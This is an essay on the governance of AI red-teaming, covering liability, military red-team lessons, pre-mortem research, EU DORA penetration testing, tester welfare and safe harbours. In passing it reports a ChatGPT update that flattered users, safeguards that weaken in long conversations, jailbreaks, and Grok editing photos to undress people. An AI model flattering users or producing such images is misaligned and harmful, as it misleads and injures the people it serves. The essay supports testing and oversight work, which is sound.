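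People who accept this still disagree about which should come first. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, writing in Lawfare, regard lawsuits as useful but secondary, and would probably choose regulation if they could have only one. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly finds tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, reasonably suited to many ordinary harms but weak for governing the development of the most capable models. It notes that juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, which makes it hard for a company to know what a risk will cost. Gabriel Weil replies that liability deals directly with the basic problem that developers create risks other people bear.

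Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether a court can judge a company's decision to release a product at all. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil thinks negligence law looks only at precautions, so it can't hold a company liable if it took every known precaution with a model that was still too dangerous. Weil therefore favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can itself be careless. If courts accept this, a company could owe damages for the decision to release, which would give it a financial reason to ask beforehand whether the product should exist.

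### How incidents become the next tests

Remedies also improve later testing, because incidents reveal problems that testers failed to imagine. For example, OpenAI decided to test for flattery because of its April update. After its long-running model misbehaved in staff use, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests. The company reports that as the model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in actual use. This is OpenAI's account of its own work, but it addresses the right question, since a test is useful only if its results predict how the model will behave in use.

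Lawsuits can also supply tests, because plaintiffs have a reason to find out what a company knew. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that private lawyers' investigations directly helped to start some American car recalls. He also cites studies suggesting that the harm a lawsuit does to a company's reputation deters it more than the compensation it has to pay. Any developer can act on the Raines' criticism of single-message tests without waiting for a verdict.

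Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could learn before an incident happens by continuing to measure how close real questions come to producing a harmful answer. The developer could then use the same straight-line forecast to estimate how much longer the product can run at low risk. Because the measurements would come from current use, new kinds of questions asked after release would also be less of a problem.

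Companies can easily waste the lessons of past incidents. If a developer trains its model on tests based on those incidents, the model's results on them are no longer reliable evidence of its safety, so developers should keep some of the tests out of training. Other developers can't learn from an incident that is kept secret, and a settlement can end a lawsuit before the evidence comes out in court.

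Courts are also much slower than AI development. A trial of the Raines' claims would now produce evidence about a model that ChatGPT no longer offers. Testers will learn more from that evidence by looking for the general weakness, such as safeguards that weaken in long conversations, than by trying to reproduce that model's exact words.

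## What makes a red team change a decision

Scytl had known since 2017 about the flaw in its voting software, and some of OpenAI's testers felt the April update was off, but neither warning was enough. Someone has to act on what a red team finds. The US military had this problem long before AI companies did, and the Defense Science Board described it frankly in its 2003 report to the Pentagon.

### Why military red teams failed

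The board called the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best" and listed the usual causes of failure:

- The team doesn't take its assignment seriously. Members of the board's task force had served on red teams themselves and had rarely received a clear objective.
- The organisation captures the team, or the team starts guessing what its sponsor wants to hear.
- The team is too far from the people who make the decision.
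- The team has too little contact with the people whose plan it is attacking, who come to see it as "just another sideline critic".
- The team leaks its findings, and the decision-makers stop trusting it.

A red team therefore has to stay close enough to a project to understand it without becoming part of it. Two of the board's examples show how much a team's influence depends on the arrangements around it.

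In the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, small groups of young officers and civil servants with recent engineering degrees looked for ways to defeat American missile defences. They had no classified information and used ordinary tools and commercial electronics. They completed over a dozen missions, and in several cases the devices they built went through flight tests. Yet the board couldn't tell whether their work had much effect on the missile defence programme.

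The Navy's programme for protecting its ballistic missile submarines did better. Since the early 1970s, its staff had looked for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They had stable funding, access to the details of the submarines, and freedom to criticise. They reported directly to a senior official who was outside the submarine programme's management and could order repairs. The board thought these conditions largely explained why the programme had stayed effective for so long.

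This is the judgement of experienced people, and the board did not measure how often each arrangement worked. The difference between the two programmes is still instructive, because the young engineers had proved their point about as convincingly as anyone could.

### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

An organisation can also tell someone to disagree. Whether this helps depends on what it is compared with. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with expert advice alone. *Uncovering hidden profiles* describes a later experiment with teams whose members each held only some of the facts needed to find the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate chose better than teams that just talked, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out.

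The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who sincerely disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes her first experiment, in which groups of four sat behind partitions and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation in an injury case, and all the participants favoured a low sum. The experimenters had written the replies in advance. In some groups nobody disagreed. In others, one person argued for a high sum, either sincerely or as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request, using the same arguments in both cases.

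Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their original position. Facing a devil's advocate therefore seems to have made them surer of that position.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, measured the solutions people proposed. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one version the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three the experimenter asked her to play devil's advocate, and her own view was either unknown, opposed to the script or in agreement with it. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they faced the sincere dissenter. The devil's advocate did not have this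 effect even when she believed her objections and the others knew she did.

Critics on an ethical red team are playing an assigned part, so managers could listen to them politely and come away more confident about the launch.

However, the experiments held the arguments constant, which removed the main benefit of a red team, finding something that nobody else knows. The officials in Washington did not have to judge whether the Michigan team was sincere, because the team had made their voting website play Michigan's fight song. Sincerity probably matters more when critics have nothing to demonstrate and must persuade people that a product is degrading or unfair, as ethical red teams often will.

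An organisation can reduce the problem by choosing people who already doubt the project and letting them decide what to attack, though even sincere critics may not change the decision. The Catholic Church abolished its traditional devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered making Mother Teresa a saint, it invited one of her fiercest critics, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against her. According to Spirituality & Health, the Church heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

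### What a pre-mortem changes

Klein cited a 30% improvement in favour of pre-mortems. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that people in the 1989 study behind that figure gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome, and that the researchers did not check whether the reasons were any good.

Collins also summarises a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins. They gave 178 students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak and had them assess it in one of five ways. Students who did a pre-mortem lost about twice as much confidence in the plan as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. After the students suggested improvements, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

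Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop. Their 53 students judged a university's plan to make everyone change their email password within five days of a possible security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed, some that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell most among those who imagined failure, a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 students, people working alone did not differ significantly from groups, but a sample that small could easily miss a difference.

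These experiments measured confidence, and losing confidence is useful only if the plan deserves less of it. In 2016, Gallop and his co-authors came closer to testing whether a pre-mortem helps people find a plan's flaws. As Collins describes it, they put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave them 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. Senior academics marked the results without knowing which technique each team had used. Compared with teams that brainstormed, teams that did a pre-mortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to spot the unexpected problems that people had missed in the historical case behind the exercise.

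This is the best evidence for Beard's first step, although the teams were revising an imaginary plan and had no budget or reputation to protect. Gandhi (2021) ran larger studies, one with 937 people predicting basketball results, and advised caution about the secondary effects of pre-mortems. None of this research tested whether a pre-mortem leads a company to cancel something it wants to sell.

### When to bring the critics in

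The Defense Science Board found that organisations too often called for a red team after serious problems had appeared or after they had spent too much. Officers developing new ways of fighting told the board they wanted critics before large amounts of money, "and therefore egos / careers", depended on an idea. But the board warned that a heavy-handed red team could kill a promising idea if the team arrived too early.

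Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta want critics throughout. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, they divide the life of an AI system into seven stages and give the red team different work at each:

| Stage | What the red team examines |
|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the problem needs AI at all, and who might misuse the system |
| Design | How parts could fail together, and how users might come to rely on it too much |
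| Data | Whom the data leaves out, and whether someone could tamper with it |
| Development | Borrowed code, training choices and connections to other systems |
| Deployment | What happens under real demand, and whether an update can be reversed |
| Maintenance | Slow declines in accuracy, fairness or safety that monitoring could miss |
| Retirement | What happens to stored data, and to people who depend on the system |

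A red team might have predicted that users would object when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, but few people would think to red-team a plan to switch off a product.

Red-teaming may be most valuable at the inception stage. Majumdar and his co-authors want the people behind a project to state what they "absolutely cannot allow it to do". If they write this down before anyone has invested much, later testers have a standard to test against, much like the load that the 777's wing had to bear. Red-teaming at inception also addresses the board's worry about killing ideas early, because critics can set conditions without demanding that the project stop.

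Nobody seems to have tested the seven stages as a whole, and the paper proposing them admits that practices from computer security may not transfer well to AI. A small company could not afford a separate team at each stage, but it could probably manage a short meeting at inception and a proper attack before release.

### Distance, access and the power to stop

A red team most needs independence from the people running the project. The Navy's critics worked for the Navy, but the managers of the submarine programme could not bury their reports. Organisers can still control what a formally independent red team does. In Millennium Challenge, a large military exercise in 2002, the officer playing the enemy commander was supposed to have some freedom of action, but the Defense Science Board concluded that the organisers had arranged events so tightly that free play was impossible.

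How much a red team should see depends on what it is trying to learn. The young engineers attacking missile defences were more useful because they knew no secrets, so they showed what an unsophisticated enemy could do. A tester who has only ChatGPT's public interface can imitate an ordinary user fairly well, but can't tell whether a reward signal is pushing the model towards flattery. Some of the missile defence agency's other red teams had little contact with the designers, and their descriptions of enemy countermeasures seldom affected the programme. Teams that exchanged detailed information with the designers were hard to keep going.

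The board wanted a red team to have "top cover", meaning protection by senior leaders, and a process that made managers consider its findings seriously, even if they then rejected them. It did not ask for the red team to have a veto. The Air Force's red team judged itself by whether its data had changed a development plan or a purchase. In one case the Air Force limited the first production run and got a better product from a later upgrade.

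A veto would have drawbacks. Managers who know that a team can stop a launch have a stronger reason to staff it with friendly people, and the team may object to everything for fear of blame. A power to delay might work better. The red team could hold up a release for a fixed period, say two weeks, until a named executive had answered each serious finding in writing. The company could still go ahead, but someone would have to take responsibility. A delay would have suited OpenAI's April update, since the uneasy testers needed time to work out what was wrong.

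Outsiders with political authority can also make an organisation listen. In 1998 a commission created by Congress and led by Donald Rumsfeld re-examined the threat from foreign missiles. The board thought the commission had perhaps influenced the management of missile defence more than any other outside review, and had made officials more willing to accept later red teams. But influence does not prove that a red team is right. The commission saw the same data as the intelligence agencies and reached different conclusions.

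### Attack tests on European financial firms

European law now combines several of these arrangements for banks and other financial firms. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) took effect on 17 January 2025. It makes some of them undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which hired attackers copy the methods of criminals or hostile states likely to target that particular firm. The process works roughly as follows:

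1. National or European regulators choose the firms, using criteria in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025). The smallest are exempt. A chosen firm must hold a test at least every three years, and the regulator can make it more or less frequent, according to Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022).
2. The firm works out which of its critical functions to test, and the regulator has to approve the scope.
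3. A company from outside the firm studies who might attack it and how.
4. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. They use the live systems that serve customers, as the text in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26* requires. Only a small group inside the firm knows about the test, so the defenders behave as they would on any other day.
5. The attackers report within four weeks of finishing. Within ten weeks, they and the defenders must also go through the attack together, and the defenders must write a report of their own. These periods come from DORA TLPT's *DORA Article 26. Threat-Led Penetration Testing, in full*, an independent guide.
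6. The firm sends the regulator a summary of the findings, a plan for repairs, and documents showing that it followed the rules. The regulator then issues a certificate.

A firm may use its own staff as attackers if the regulator agrees. ISO Docs' *Article 27, Requirements For Testers For The Carrying Out Of TLPT* lists the conditions, which include that the regulator has checked that the firm has enough resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. The firm must still hire outside testers for every third test, and the most important banks must always use them.

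The weakest part is the check on repairs. The certificate confirms that the firm ran the test properly, not that it fixed anything. But the regulator has the repair plan and can ask about it during ordinary supervision, and the next group of attackers can try the same weak point again.

It is too early to know whether the system prevents real attacks. According to DORA TLPT's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing, explained*, the detailed rules have applied only since July 2025, and firms have until January 2028 to complete the first round. In *Threat-led penetration testing (TLPT)*, Mroczka and Piekutowski (2026), one of whom works for Poland's financial regulator, still describe the approach as new in Poland.

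### What would carry over to AI

The regulator's control over the scope of testing is most worth copying, because developers often leave out the tests that matter. A regulator reading xAI's test plan for Grok's image editor could have asked why the plan did not cover requests to undress people in photographs. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, does not require any authority to approve a developer's test plan.

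Outside intelligence could carry over as well. For a chatbot, a report on likely victims would replace the report on likely attackers. Doctors, teachers and support groups could write it, drawing on complaints about earlier products. The fixed deadlines and the joint review by attackers and defenders would need little change. Unannounced attacks would also suit the systems AI companies use to monitor their own agents, which METR has already tested.

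Other parts of bank testing would transfer badly to AI. A bank's testers attack a system that is already in use, but for a new AI model that would mean waiting until after release. Three years between tests is far too long when models change every few months. Everyone at a bank also agrees that a stranger moving money is a failure, while people disagree about when a friendly chatbot has become manipulative. Testers can prove that they could have stolen from a bank without taking anything, but proving that a chatbot makes lonely people worse off requires studying lonely people who have been harmed.

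An attack test under DORA can lead a financial firm to improve its security, but it doesn't prompt anyone to ask whether the firm should exist or offer the service.

### Who takes part, and who uses the findings

In its study, Data & Society found that most red-teaming exercises on generative AI followed the same routine. Organisers gathered critical thinkers, gave them access to a system, invited them to try to make it produce unwanted output, and analysed the results to correct the model and test later ones. The developer controls access and decides on the repairs, so members of the public contribute mainly by testing the system.

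Public events let people judge systems that companies have already built, but not shape those still in development, which the researchers call a "power asymmetry". They ask whether the public is something to protect or a resource for companies to use. They think the events have the benefit of teaching people how AI systems fail, but people who want a different product need to be involved much earlier.

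Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues examine testers' working conditions in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024). They work for Microsoft Research but say they used no internal company information. Employees have secure jobs and know how the model works, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from raising concerns in public. Outside experts may receive free use of the product or bragging rights instead of money. Developers also hire many casual workers through data companies, often overseas, where they have less protection.

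These arrangements affect what the team finds. A casual worker paid by the task has no reason to question whether the product should exist, and nobody to raise it with. Recruiting people from groups that a product may harm can help the team find more problems, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that companies may exploit these recruits by asking them to explain their own mistreatment for little or nothing in return. Paying them and telling them afterwards what the company changed would both help.

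### The strain on testers

A tester may spend the day imagining how a child abuser, a terrorist or a stalker would use a product, then reading the output. One tester told the Boston Globe that the job's motto could be "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work", a line Gillespie and colleagues quote.

Gillespie and colleagues compare red-teaming with content moderation, in which people remove violent and abusive material from social networks. Some moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and sued their employers. Red-teaming may add "moral injury", the distress people feel after acting against their own values, because testers have to produce the abuse as well as look at it. There was little direct research on AI testers when Gillespie and colleagues wrote, so nobody could say how common such harm was.

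Employers can warn testers about the material, let them refuse subjects and give them regular breaks. Judging from research on moderators, contact with other testers also seems to help, but confidentiality agreements can limit it. Offering therapy is not enough if people are afraid to use it. Nobody consulted the therapists on call at the 2023 DEF CON contest. The organisers took this as a sign of safety, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that there are other explanations.

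Automated testing could spare people some of this, but someone still has to decide whether the results are harmful. Gillespie and colleagues fear that companies will spend less on looking after the few people who still do this work.

### Secrecy and publication

The Pentagon's advisers listed leaks among the reasons red teams fail, because managers will not show their weaknesses to people who might tell a newspaper. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) went further to prevent leaks when they ran pre-mortems in government. They worked in a small trusted group and kept no written record, since even the news that officials had imagined a strategy failing might weaken support for it.

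This probably makes the conversation more honest, but it leaves no evidence of a warning. If the project later fails, leaders can say nobody could have known. In Switzerland, publication made the flaws hard to ignore.

The two needs arise at different times, so a company could meet both. It could keep the discussion private while the red team is working, then publish the main findings and its response when it releases the product. It would have to withhold some details, such as instructions for a working attack, but a regulator could read those in confidence, as financial regulators can. However, the risk of lawsuits makes a company unlikely to publish much unless the law requires or rewards it.

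### A safe harbour for outside testers

Many useful testers are researchers, journalists or curious customers who have no agreement with the developer. Trying to make a model misbehave may break its terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or sue them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* therefore recommends a safe harbour for testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules.

The recommendation is part of a larger scheme for reporting faults, which draws on work by Shayne Longpre and colleagues. Testers would fill in a standard form, and a coordination centre would pass each report to everyone concerned. For example, Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could subscribe to those about cybersecurity. Sharing reports would be useful because the same trick often works on several companies' models.

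A safe harbour is worth little unless it protects researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. A researcher whose account is closed halfway through a study loses the study, even if nobody sues. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors, or customers whose private data the tester has exposed. Where the test itself may be a crime, as with child abuse imagery, only a change in the law can protect the tester.

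Developers have good reasons to be careful. A request for help with a nerve agent looks the same in the company's records whether it comes from a researcher or a poisoner, and a poisoner could claim to be a researcher. A tester who publishes a working jailbreak before anyone can fix it also helps people with worse intentions. For the most dangerous subjects, it seems reasonable to protect only testers who registered in advance.

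Conditions on when testers can publish can easily end up silencing them, as Swiss Post's did by letting the company extend the waiting period. A fairer rule would set a deadline that the developer can't extend alone. It would also let testers publish findings that wouldn't help an attacker, such as evidence that a chatbot flatters people.

### Whether the law should require red-teaming

Participants in the RAND workshop that Hicks and colleagues describe regarded red-teaming as one tool among several and "not a governance mechanism in itself". They thought any duties governments impose should cover risk management as a whole and let organisations choose their methods.

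This has considerable merit. A requirement without details would be as easy to satisfy as the one in President Biden's order. A detailed requirement would be harder to evade but could keep companies running tests from 2023 on models from 2027. Some dangers also call for other methods, such as studying users over several months.

The experience with X is the best argument on the other side. The EU's Digital Services Act left X considerable freedom in assessing its risks, and X left out Grok. A company that doesn't want to find a problem can leave it out of its risk assessment, but it is harder to leave out the result of a test in which an outsider asks the product to undress a stranger in a photo.

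DORA both requires financial firms to manage their technological risks and makes attack tests compulsory for those that regulators select. AI law could also combine the two, by requiring every large developer to manage its risks and specifying a few tests for harms that people already understand, such as flattery, sexual deepfakes and help with weapons. A regulator could revise the list of tests each year and approve their scope.

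A law of this kind would still do little to make anyone seriously consider whether a product should exist, because an inspector can check that a company asked the question but not that it was willing to accept the answer. The Defense Science Board thought that an organisation's culture might matter more than any formal arrangement, and that the organisations most in need of red teams were often the most hostile to them. For those organisations, a rule that lets someone outside the organisation delay a release is likely to achieve more than another internal team.
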